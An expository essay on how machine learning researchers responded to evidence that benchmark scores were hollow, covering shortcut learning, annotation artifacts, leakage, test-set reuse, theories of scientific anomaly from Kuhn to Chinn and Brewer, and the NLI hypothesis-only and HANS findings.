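# How machine learning communities responded to evidence that benchmark success was hollow

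## Benchmarks and the ways their scores can mislead

In machine learning, a benchmark is a public task with data, a scoring rule and usually a ranking, which researchers use to compare models. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting a large set of internal numbers to fit examples, unlike older software, which followed rules a programmer wrote. Benchmarks exist for recognising objects in photographs, answering questions about a text, translating, writing code and much else, and most are named after the ability they are meant to test. Since about 2016, many studies have shown that high scores on well-known benchmarks came in part from something other than the named ability, such as accidental cues in the data, answers that were already in the model's training data, or grading rules that accepted bad work. A score is hollow when, for reasons like these, it does not support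 the claims of ability that people based on it.

### Training, testing and the leaderboard

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and test sets, a metric and a public leaderboard. MNIST, a 1998 benchmark of handwritten digits, has all four. The problem is to identify the digit in a small greyscale image. The model learns from 60,000 training images, and the 10,000 test images are used only to score it. The metric is the share of test images the model misclassifies. The leaderboard was a list that the computer scientist Yann LeCun kept on his website for some years. A February 1999 snapshot, reprinted in the textbook chapter *Datasets*, shows error rates from 12.0% for a simple linear method down to 0.7% for the best neural network.

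The top entry on a benchmark leaderboard is called the "state of the art", or SOTA. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) traces the phrase to eighteenth-century writing on technical subjects such as navigation. In machine learning it now means only first place on some metric, and researchers usually justify a new method by showing that it takes first place. Methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, and the best ones have such similar scores that researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart. They call this saturation.

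The reason for keeping a test set back is that a model can memorise. A lookup table that stored every training image with its label would make no errors on the training set and would be useless on the next envelope. Scoring on unseen images removes that possibility, and under the right conditions it does more, because the test score then estimates how the model would do on all further cases of the same kind. In symbols, the average error on *n* test items,

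R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

estimates the expected error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where f is the model, xᵢ a test item, yᵢ its correct answer and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice. The test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from one and the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. Size is the easiest condition to check. For a model that is right on 90% of cases, the standard error of the score is 3 percentage points with 100 test items and 0.3 points with 10,000.

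But the guarantee covers only new cases from the same source. It doesn't establish how the model would do on cases from elsewhere or how it arrives at its answers. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of AI competitions, argues that this is the wrong kind of newness for models that generate text or images, because people expect such models to cope with completely unfamiliar input. On this view, no test item should closely resemble anything in the training data.

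### Where the practice came from

Shared test data go back at least to 1959, when Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles in a doctoral thesis on handwriting recognition and mailed his dataset to other researchers. Sharing test data became standard practice because of a dispute over speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Laboratories research executive who had supervised the team that developed the transistor, attacked the whole field of speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of an IBM speech researcher, quotes the letter at length. Pierce thought that glamour and deceit had attracted the field's funding. He wrote that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did little or failed in some obscure way. He called this work "an experience, not an experiment", since nobody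 gained any sure knowledge from it.

Pierce had already chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the US government to stop funding machine translation. According to Liberman, the letter was even more devastating. Most American companies and academics either limited themselves to small problems, such as recognising isolated words from one speaker, or stayed out of speech recognition.

Jelinek's group at IBM, which he joined in 1972, met the complaint by comparing algorithms on stable training and test sets, with a metric that a computer calculated and nobody could adjust afterwards. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, built a new speech programme on the same idea and made research groups compete on the same material. One early product was TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 utterances by 630 speakers. The prototype, released on CD-ROM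 in December 1988, was already split into training and test data.

Liberman calls this the "common task method", though it is also known as the "common task framework". He thinks DARPA at first mainly wanted to persuade sceptics that the new programme would avoid glamour and deceit. Many researchers complained that the constant tests felt like being back in kindergarten. But the method made it easier for newcomers to join, since the task and materials were ready for them, and it gave the field common goals. It also produced a record of gradual improvement that could justify decades of funding before any successful product existed. In a later talk that Campolo cites, Liberman said that researchers who had objected to the tests were soon running them on themselves as often as they could, and he compared the cycle of testing to an addictive gambling game.

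Liberman describes fixed data and automatic scoring as nearly proof against glamour and deceit. They worked well against researchers' exaggerations but offered much less protection against a badly designed task. If a system can pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure, every competitor is scored on the same flawed test, and the leaderboard still shows steady progress.

### Five faults

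To illustrate the main faults, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 test questions. Each gives a short news passage and a statement, and the model must say whether the statement is true or false according to the passage. Half the statements are true, so guessing scores about 50%.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In the invented benchmark, a model might answer "true" whenever the statement repeats most of the passage's words. That rule could score 85% and still wrongly answer "true" when the passage says a minister sued a newspaper and the statement says the newspaper sued the minister.

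A held-out test cannot show whether a model has learned the intended rule if other rules work equally well on the test data. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the shapes moved. At least three rules solve the original task. The network could judge by shape, judge by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three pass any test set drawn in the same way as the training set, so researchers cannot tell from the score which one the network uses. Only a test that differs systematically from the training data, called an out-of-distribution test, can distinguish them. The problem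 can arise even when researchers follow good practice, the split between training and test data is clean, and the answers are correct.

An annotation artifact is a cue to the answer that a dataset's human writers or labellers left in it through the way they worked. Suppose the writers of the invented benchmark, in a hurry to produce false statements, made most of them by exaggerating, so that "always" and "every" appear mainly in the false ones. A model that reads only the statements, without the passages, might then score 75%. Researchers call such a model a partial-input baseline. If it scores above chance, part of the question was unnecessary. An artifact in the data creates an opportunity for a shortcut, which is a rule that a model follows. Many shortcuts also arise without annotation artifacts. Cows usually stand on grass, for example, and Geirhos and colleagues cite image classifiers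 that failed to recognise a cow on a beach.

Leakage, or contamination, is the presence of test questions, answers, or equivalent information in a model's training data. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 invented questions were on a web page with their answers, and the model trained on that page. It gets all 300 right from memory and 60% of the remaining 700, which makes 720 correct answers and a score of 72%. The questions may still be excellent, and a model that had not seen them would get an accurate score. *Datasets* uses "leakage" more broadly, for any spurious link between input and answer that data collection has created, as in the apocryphal story of a classifier that told Russian tanks from American ones by the weather in the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues would call that a shortcut. Leakage in the narrower sense became hard to rule out once models trained on large parts of the internet,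 because evaluators then neither know nor control what a model has seen, as *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out.

Wrong labels and faulty graders are problems with scoring. If the invented benchmark's answer key is wrong on 50 questions, a model that answers everything correctly gets 95%. When the errors fall at random on a share *e* of true-or-false questions, a model with true accuracy *a* scores a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e on average. With 5% errors, true accuracies of 90% and 80% become scores of 86% and 77%, which are both lower and closer together. A faulty grader can instead raise scores. If it accepts any reply that contains the right word, a model that writes "true or false" every time scores 100%.

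Scores on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, can overstate or understate a model's ability. Each picture has one official label, although Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of the pictures have several plausible ones. The competition therefore allowed five guesses per picture. They point out that a model gets full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer if it guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". If the same dog is sitting on a street and the model guesses two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, it gets no marks.

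The remaining fault is overfitting through repeated use of one test set. A team could submit 200 versions of a random-guessing model to the invented benchmark. By luck, some would score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. If the team reversed the answers of those below 50% and had all 200 vote on each question, the vote would score about 64% on the test set but 50% on fresh questions. The team would never have seen the test answers, but it would have gained information about them from the scores. According to a Google blog post, the trouble starts as soon as a team changes its model in response to an earlier test score, because the model and test data are then no longer independent. A 1973 textbook already warned against "training on the testing data", and a later one advised researchers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end.

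Repeated scoring on the same test set can produce false gains. For questions with two possible answers, it was already known that the false gain after *k* scored attempts on *n* items can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to √(k/n). Feldman and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the limit is lower when there are many possible answers. In practice, the damage has been smaller than textbooks warned. The Google post describes unreliable leaderboards as common in machine learning competitions, but the systematic evidence suggests otherwise. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than one hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where a public ranking ran throughout and a separate test set, used only once, decided the winner. It compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial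 overfitting.

Shortcuts, artifacts, leakage and repeated testing all tend to inflate benchmark scores. Training and competition both select for whatever raises the score, so the winning model is likely to benefit from any flaw that helps. Random errors in the answer key are not selected for in this way, and they mostly lower the scores of good models. The two kinds of fault can occur together and partly conceal each other. If the invented benchmark has 50 wrong answers in its key, a score of 98% should worry its owners, because a model can match a wrong answer only by being wrong itself or by having been exposed to the key.

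### Three claims that rest on a score

Between 2010 and 2015, the best reported error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. People have drawn at least three conclusions from such numbers, and each needs different evidence.

One claim is that the model has the ability being tested, for example that the 2015 winner can recognise objects. Buyers and regulators mostly care about this claim. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, note that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in classifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Any of the five faults can undermine the claim, and leakage can undermine it for one model while its rivals' scores remain sound. Geirhos and colleagues, adapting a rule from the psychology of animal behaviour, caution against crediting a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain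 the result. They add that neural networks may well acquire high-level abilities, so a hollow score does not show that the ability is missing.

Another conclusion is that *this benchmark measures the ability*, whichever model is tested. Psychologists call this construct validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a framework from educational testing, set three conditions for drawing conclusions about a task from a benchmark: the learning problem must capture the essentials of the task, the data must represent its categories adequately, and the metric must reflect success at it. Annotation artifacts and bad graders directly undermine construct validity. So does the evidence, cited by Geirhos and colleagues, that networks can do well on ImageNet largely by detecting patches of texture, using little information about the object's shape.

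The last claim is that *raising benchmark scores is progress*. This can hold even when the scores are wrong. For example, if leakage added 12 points to every model's score, every score would be false but the ranking would still be right. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is much stronger evidence of which model is better than of how good any model is, and the Max Planck essay goes further and treats rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. A researcher who learns that a score was hollow can therefore withdraw the claim about the model or the claim about the benchmark and keep competing for the top of the leaderboard.

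## How scientists handle results that contradict what they believe

An anomaly is a result that contradicts what a research community expects or assumes. Evidence that a benchmark score is hollow is an anomaly for everyone who relied on the score. Historians, philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have all studied how scientists respond to anomalies. Some of their accounts explain how a whole field behaves, and others how individual scientists do, so they often complement each other.

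### Puzzles and crises

The best-known account is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn used "paradigm" for the theories, methods and model solutions that a field shares, and "normal science" for the everyday research that takes them for granted. Normal science extends and refines existing knowledge, and does not aim to find new kinds of fact or theory. When a result contradicts the paradigm, researchers treat it as a puzzle and assume that it has a solution. If someone fails to find the solution, colleagues doubt that person's skill before they doubt the paradigm.

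Kuhn thought that most anomalies can wait. In the chapter *Response to Crisis*, he wrote that there are always some discrepancies and that normal work resolves most of them sooner or later. A scientist who stopped to examine every one would seldom get significant work done. Even a large discrepancy that everyone acknowledges can therefore remain unresolved for years without causing alarm.

A crisis, in which a field loses confidence in its paradigm, requires more than an ordinary anomaly. The anomaly may contradict one of the paradigm's basic generalisations. It may block an application that people need, as errors in Ptolemy's astronomy hindered work on the calendar before Copernicus. Or it may resist solution for so long that the field's leading figures take it up and propose conflicting repairs. Even then, Kuhn argued, scientists do not drop a paradigm until they have another to adopt.

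Scientists can disagree about whether a finding is a puzzle to solve within a theory or a refutation of it. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* gives an example from the study of burning, in which Joseph Priestley thought he had solved a puzzle within the phlogiston theory, while Antoine Lavoisier saw evidence against it. Kuhn found no sharp line between the two readings.

Rachel Laudan, Larry Laudan and Arthur Donovan later compared claims of this kind with evidence from the history of the natural sciences. According to Engelhard's summary in *Anomaly, Paradox and Progress* (1992), they found that scientists neither ignored a theory's problems nor abandoned it at once. Scientists usually looked for a repair that was more than an excuse. If they found none, they were likely to give the theory up, especially when a rival could explain the problem. This supports Kuhn on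 the importance of rivals, but suggests that scientists attend to anomalies more actively than the phrase "set aside" implies.

### Repairing a theory

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists could reasonably defend a theory against contrary results, but that some defences were much better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his account of science as a radical revision of Karl Popper's, which made refutation the mark of science.

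Lakatos worked this out first for mathematics, in *Proofs and Refutations*. An imaginary class discusses the conjecture that V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube fits, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a student proposes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

In monster-barring, the conjecture's defenders deny that the hollow cube is a polyhedron and tighten the definition to exclude it. In exception-barring, they accept the counterexample and retreat to a claim that looks safe, such as that the formula holds for all convex polyhedra. Lakatos preferred lemma incorporation. A lemma is an intermediate step in a proof, and the class's proof began by removing one face and stretching the remaining surface flat. This step fails for the hollow cube because it has two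 separate surfaces. The class therefore adds the step to the theorem as a condition, so the theorem now says that the formula holds for polyhedra that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. The class now knows why the formula failed for the hollow cube and which other solids might cause the same problem.

Researchers could make any of these three moves when a reading benchmark turns out to be flawed. They would be monster-barring if they declared that it was never a real reading test, and exception-barring if they limited the claim to short news items. Lemma incorporation would require them to name the assumption that failed, for example that nobody can answer the questions without the passage, and check it on every later benchmark.

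For the natural sciences, Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, proposed judging a series of theories instead of a single one. A research programme has a hard core of propositions that its supporters have decided not to give up. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and supporters revise the belt when a prediction fails. Astronomers did this in the 1840s when Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit. They kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to its predicted position. Lakatos called such repairs progressive because they led to new predictions that came true. He called a programme degenerating when its supporters only adjusted it to fit what they already knew.

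Lakatos did not write about benchmarks, but on one plausible reading of his terms, the hard core is the claim that raising benchmark scores is progress. The protective belt would contain the other two claims that people base on a score, that a particular model has an ability and that a particular benchmark measures it. Researchers could then give up any number of models and datasets and still believe that higher scores are progress. If this reading is right, evidence of hollow scores should lead researchers to discard many datasets but few leaderboards. The reading would be wrong if they stopped treating higher scores as progress in response to that evidence.

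Even on this reading, a researcher may have good grounds for keeping the core claim about progress, because rankings can be right when every score is inflated. Lakatos's distinction helps judge the repairs. A researcher who blames a dataset is in effect predicting that models will do well on a repaired version only if they have the ability. If the next dataset has the same fault, the repair has explained nothing beyond the case that prompted it.

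### Disputes about the test itself

Kuhn and Lakatos mostly discuss results that scientists accept as real. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a dispute over whether a result was real. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts, by measuring tiny vibrations in large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, but this counted against Weber only if their detectors were good.

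In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins described a problem he called the experimenter's regress. Physicists would judge a gravitational wave detector good if it gave the right result. But the right result depended on whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins concluded that experiments alone could not break this circle, and that physicists settled the dispute partly by judging one another's competence and honesty.

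The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin objected that physicists had ordinary scientific reasons for deciding against Weber. For instance, they had fed artificial pulses into the detectors, and Weber's method of analysis picked these up less well than his rivals' methods did. Collins thought this shifted the disagreement to whether real gravitational waves resembled the pulses, since the test was fair only if they did, and Weber doubted it. Franklin's objection still has force, because a test can provide good evidence even if it is open to some dispute.

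The same circularity can arise when a model passes one reading test and fails another, because people will find fault with whichever test contradicts their belief about whether the model can read. A partial-input baseline settles one point even if people disagree about which test is sound, because a model that never received the passages cannot have used them to get its score. The baseline does not show what a model does when it has the passages.

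In 1987, the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Elihu Gerson added that scientists can change their minds about what kind of anomaly they have found. They distinguished mistakes, artifacts, fraud and discoveries. Roughly, a mistake is an error in carrying out the work, an artifact is an effect that the method itself produces, and a discovery is a real and unexpected feature of the world. Star and Gerson paid most attention to artifacts. Scientists may first suspect an artifact and later establish that it exists, or they may come to accept one they used to find unacceptable. An artifact's importance, its visibility and the means of controlling it can also change.

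Their detailed case follows one anomaly in brain research from 1870 to the 1980s. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig made a dog's limbs move by applying electric current to particular spots on its brain, and many researchers then assigned each ability its own area. But animals and patients often regained an ability after damage to the area assigned to it. Some researchers replied that another part of the brain had taken over, which let them keep their map of abilities.

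The word "artifact" has proved hard to define. *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, describes how Talia Dan-Cohen looked for a standard definition in the philosophy of science and found none. She and the philosopher Carl Craver then set out to write a quick paper supplying one, but this was much harder than they expected. Researchers learn to look for the routine artifacts of their field, but less familiar ones can start controversies in which people risk their careers.

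On Star and Gerson's account, researchers can change how they treat a benchmark's fault even if the fault remains. If some of the benchmark's questions leaked, researchers might at first reject every score on it. Some years later, they might accept scores reported with an estimate of the leakage, although the questions would be just as exposed as before.

### Seven responses

*The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) contains the most detailed list of ways a person can respond to data that contradict their theory. Chinn and Brewer, both psychologists, wanted to know why pupils so often keep their old ideas after a classroom demonstration has contradicted them. They found the same responses among pupils, other adults and scientists, and sorted them by whether the person accepts the data as valid, can explain why the data are right or wrong, and changes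 the theory.

The invented benchmark described earlier has 1,000 true-or-false questions about news passages. A model scores 88%, and its developers conclude that it understands news reports. Another group then gives the same model the questions without the passages, and it still scores 80%. The developers could respond in seven ways.

| Response | Accept the data? | Explain the data? | Change the belief? | What the developers might do |
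|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | No | Publish the next model's score and never mention the finding |
| Reject | No | Yes | No | Argue that the other group's program must have left the passages in |
| Exclude | Yes, or undecided | No | No | Reply that their claim is about models that have the passage, and that guessing without it is someone else's topic |
| Hold in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | Admit that the 80% puzzles them, and expect an explanation that fits with understanding |
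| Reinterpret | Yes | Yes | No | Argue that the model knows enough about the world to tell which statements are likely to be true |
| Make peripheral changes | Yes | Yes | In part | Concede that some statements give away the answer, rewrite them, and still hold that the model understands news reports |
| Change theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Withdraw the claim that the model understands news reports |

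Chinn and Brewer found historical examples of each. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues reported unusually high levels of the metal iridium in the clay laid down when the dinosaurs died out, and argued that a meteor or comet had struck the Earth. At a later conference on mass extinctions, which Alvarez attended, the palaeontologists ignored the finding and never mentioned iridium. Other scientists reinterpreted it, accepting that the iridium was there but suggesting that it had seeped down from the limestone above.

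Scientists who reject a result usually criticise the method, as when astronomers blamed Galileo's telescope for what he saw through it. They may also attribute the result to chance, as did one critic of Weber who was "pretty sure he could get there out of pure noise". Chance would not explain the result on the invented benchmark. A model that guesses at random on 1,000 such questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 80% is about 19 standard errors above chance.

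For much of the nineteenth century, nobody knew whether Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, belonged to biology, chemistry or physics, so theorists in each field left it to others to explain. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's mechanics, but they set the problem aside and assumed that someone would eventually find a Newtonian solution.

As an example of a peripheral change, Chinn and Brewer cite an opponent of Galileo who conceded that he could see mountains on the moon but proposed that a perfectly transparent crystal sphere enclosed them, so that the moon was still a perfect sphere. A full change of theory tends to require a series of anomalies and a better alternative. The leading defenders of phlogiston adopted Lavoisier's oxygen theory one by one, after more than a decade of experiments.

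Which beliefs count as peripheral depends on which one is central. Admitting that the invented benchmark needs rewriting is a small concession for the developers, who mainly believe in their model, but a change of theory for someone whose main belief was that the benchmark measures reading.

Chinn and Brewer call every response except the last "theory-preserving" because the threatened belief survives. At first they thought their list was nearly complete. After a further test, *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) added an eighth response, saying that one is unsure whether the data are valid. The developers would be responding this way if they said they could not judge the 80% until someone had repeated the experiment.

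### What makes people change a theory

Chinn and Brewer call a belief entrenched if it has a lot of evidence behind it, explains many other things, or serves a personal or social goal. People are less likely to give up such beliefs. Scientists have named rivalry, reputation and fear of losing grants among the reasons for holding on to a theory.

Scientists more readily accept results that contradict their beliefs when they have a plausible alternative, particularly one with a mechanism. Alfred Wegener's evidence for continental drift included matching coastlines and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, but he could not name a force strong enough to move a continent. The idea became respectable only when plate tectonics supplied a mechanism. In a study of adolescents who believed that an object's weight determines how much water it displaces, more than 70% switched within one session to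 the correct theory, that volume does. Experiments alone persuaded some of them, and others changed their minds after someone told them the correct principle.

Contrary data are also more persuasive when they come from a credible source, leave little room for reinterpretation, and include separate studies that address separate objections. After discovering X-rays, Wilhelm Röntgen spent eight weeks working in secret to try to rule out every objection he could think of. In one laboratory task, 91% of people who received unambiguous evidence against their hypothesis moved to a correct or partly correct one, whereas most of those who received ambiguous evidence kept theirs. People also examine contrary evidence more carefully when the issue affects them or when they expect to have to justify their view to others.

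Background knowledge can oblige a person to accept a sound experiment, but it also supplies reasons to dismiss one. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students a study that contradicted their view on whether the death penalty deters crime. The students became less sure of their view, but after reading a critique of the study's methods, they were more convinced of it than at the start. Chinn and Brewer suspect that people who could have thought of the criticisms themselves would have rejected the study immediately. Machine learning researchers know many ways an experiment can go wrong, so they are well placed both to recognise a good critique and to find reasons to dismiss it.

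These factors do not reliably have the expected effect. In *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) gave 64 undergraduates a text supporting the theory that a meteor caused the extinctions, then a finding against it. Half of them also read about a rival theory, that volcanoes were the cause. The finding was either weak, based on a single experiment, or strong, designed to answer objections that earlier students had raised.

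Students who knew the rival theory lowered their belief in the meteor theory by 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and those who did not lowered it by 0.72, but the difference was not reliable. Students rated the weak and strong versions of the data about equally valid, at 5.4 and 5.6. Of the 16 students who rejected the strong data, seven attacked only one of its two independent lines of evidence. Chinn and Brewer suggest that the rival theory made no difference because undergraduates feel no pressing need for a theory of extinction. A researcher who needs some way to compare models, by contrast, might keep using a poor benchmark until a replacement appears.

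### Scientists looking at their own data

*Scientists' Responses to Anomalous Data* (Brewer and Chinn, 1994) acknowledges that much of this evidence comes from undergraduates and children. For *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton instead filmed experienced scientists at work. Two astronomers spent 53 minutes examining images of a ring-shaped galaxy, and a physicist spent 15 minutes on the output of his computer model of a laser striking a pellet. The researchers transcribed what the scientists said and noted each feature they remarked on, whether they had expected it, and how often they came back to it.

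Anomalies made up 33% of the 27 features the astronomers noticed and 44% of the physicist's nine. While they had the same image open, the astronomers referred back to an anomaly 7.4 times on average and to an expected feature 1.7 times. The physicist's averages were 5.0 and 1.2. *That’s Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data*, an earlier conference paper by Trickett, Trafton and colleagues, divided the recordings differently and reports a smaller gap for the physicist, 3.0 against 1.25, but the same pattern. The scientists also proposed explanations for most anomalies and rarely for expected features.

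One anomaly was a region of the galaxy with plenty of gas but no sign of new stars. The astronomers tried several explanations, and one astronomer suggested that they "gloss over it". But they returned to it repeatedly over about 20 minutes, proposed four more explanations and planned to model it on a computer. The physicist said he was pretty much done, then interrupted himself to worry again about a growth pattern he had apparently explained two images earlier.

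The three scientists in this study did not ignore anomalies, so it is good evidence that scientists notice surprises in their own data. It is weak evidence about how they receive an outsider's finding that threatens a shared standard. The sample was small, the scientists had found the anomalies themselves, and most of the anomalies were puzzles in Kuhn's sense. Nobody was telling the scientists in public that their past work rested on an error.

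### Communities, and good reasons to keep a belief

A list of the ways individuals respond to contradictory results does not directly describe how a community responds. Some members may reject a result while others reinterpret it or change their theory. A community can also keep a belief that few of its members would defend if asked. Suppose dataset builders regard a hollow score as a problem for theorists, and theorists regard it as a problem for dataset builders. Each group has excluded it for an understandable reason, and nobody deals with it. Kuhn, Collins, and Star and Gerson are better guides here because they wrote about how groups of scientists work.

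Responses that preserve a theory are not necessarily bad. Chinn and Brewer point out that a physics student should not give up the laws of thermodynamics after reading a newspaper report of a perpetual motion machine. They quote the physicist Richard Muller, who estimated that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery will be right 95% of the time. Accepting an anomaly can also be a mistake. Some scientists suspected that the Piltdown skull, "discovered" in England in 1912, was a chance mixture of human and ape bones. They gave up their doubts when similar fragments, planted by the forger, turned up at another site.

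When scientists defend a theory against a contrary result, they may have no way to tell at the time whether the defence is sound. Astronomers explained the odd orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune. They explained Mercury's odd orbit the same way and named the proposed planet Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravitation accounted for the orbit. The reasoning was no worse for Vulcan than it had been for Neptune, and only further observations could show that it had failed.

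The developers of the invented benchmark's model can test a defence of it in a similar way. Suppose they say that the model answers from world knowledge when the passage is missing but reads the passage when there is one. They can change the facts in the passages so that the correct answers reverse. A model that reads the passages should change its answers to match. If it gives the same answers as before, the developers have lost their best reason for keeping the claim.

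## Annotation artifacts: blaming the dataset

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction). One premise in the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" is an entailment, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral, and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is a contradiction.

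SNLI appeared in 2015 with more than 550,000 such pairs, enough to train neural networks. Its builders took the premises from captions of photographs on Flickr and paid online workers to write a hypothesis of each kind for every premise. MultiNLI, a later expansion, added fiction, letters, telephone speech and a report on the 9/11 attacks. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) cites a textbook's claim that solving the task perfectly would entail human-level understanding of language. The best model at that time got 89.3% of the SNLI test set right.

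### The second sentence alone

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained an off-the-shelf classifier using only the hypotheses, without the premises. The classifier treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right, whereas always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label. Poliak and colleagues independently ran the same experiment with a neural network and scored 69.0% on SNLI. Another researcher and a student project had also found the effect.

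To see which words gave the answer away, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each label *l* went with each word *w*:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w).

If a word gives no information about the label, each of the three labels should apply to about a third of the hypotheses containing it. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, and 88% of those hypotheses were contradictions. Workers had to contradict captions that mostly described activities, and they could do so quickly by writing that the person was asleep. "Cat" was associated with contradiction because many of the photographs showed dogs.

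Workers had habits for the other labels too. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, so a dog became an animal and a guitar an instrument. For neutral hypotheses, they added a plausible detail or purpose, which made the sentences longer. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these habits to the one example in the workers' instructions. Its premise described two dogs running through a field, its entailment mentioned "animals outdoors", and its neutral hypothesis had the dogs running "to catch a stick". Even the words that best predicted a label were fairly rare. The classifier's score came from many small cues, so deleting a few words would not have repaired the dataset.

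Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and on six the hypothesis-only model clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. Some cues came from the way a dataset was generated or from general knowledge, rather than from workers' habits. In one dataset, which a program had made by swapping words for supposed paraphrases, the false hypotheses were often ungrammatical. In another, the model could draw on general knowledge, such as that experts are sentient and a campaign is not, and it scored 86.6% without the premises, above the best published result of 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues did not consider this kind of success strictly wrong, since knowledge of the world is part of understanding language. That defence is much weaker for SNLI, where "cat" signals a contradiction only because of the photographs its builders used.

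Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that the field had overestimated its success and that models relied heavily on the artifacts. The scores support the first conclusion better than the second, because a model that followed exactly the same cues as the classifier would have got every hard item wrong, and these models got most of them right.

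### Shortcuts that use both sentences

A model can also read both sentences and still take a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models judged entailment by shared words, like the rule in the invented benchmark that confused a minister suing a newspaper with a newspaper suing a minister. When every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, the answer in MultiNLI's training set is entailment in 2,158 examples and something else in only 261, so the rule is right in 89% of such cases.

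To test the suspicion, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It targets three rules, each a special case of the one before it. A model that follows any of these rules will answer "entailment" on every pair and be wrong half the time.

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise entails anything made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
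| Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: a premise entails any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

McCoy and colleagues tested four models that had all done well on MultiNLI. One was BERT, a network that Google had first trained on a very large body of text. It scored 84% on MultiNLI. On the HANS pairs where the rules give the wrong answer, the models mostly scored below 10%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so they were consistently wrong in the way the rules predict. BERT got 0% when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object. On a sample of HANS, online workers averaged 76% and linguists 97%. The workers did about equally well whether the rules gave the right or the wrong answer, which suggests that the rules didn't cause their mistakes.

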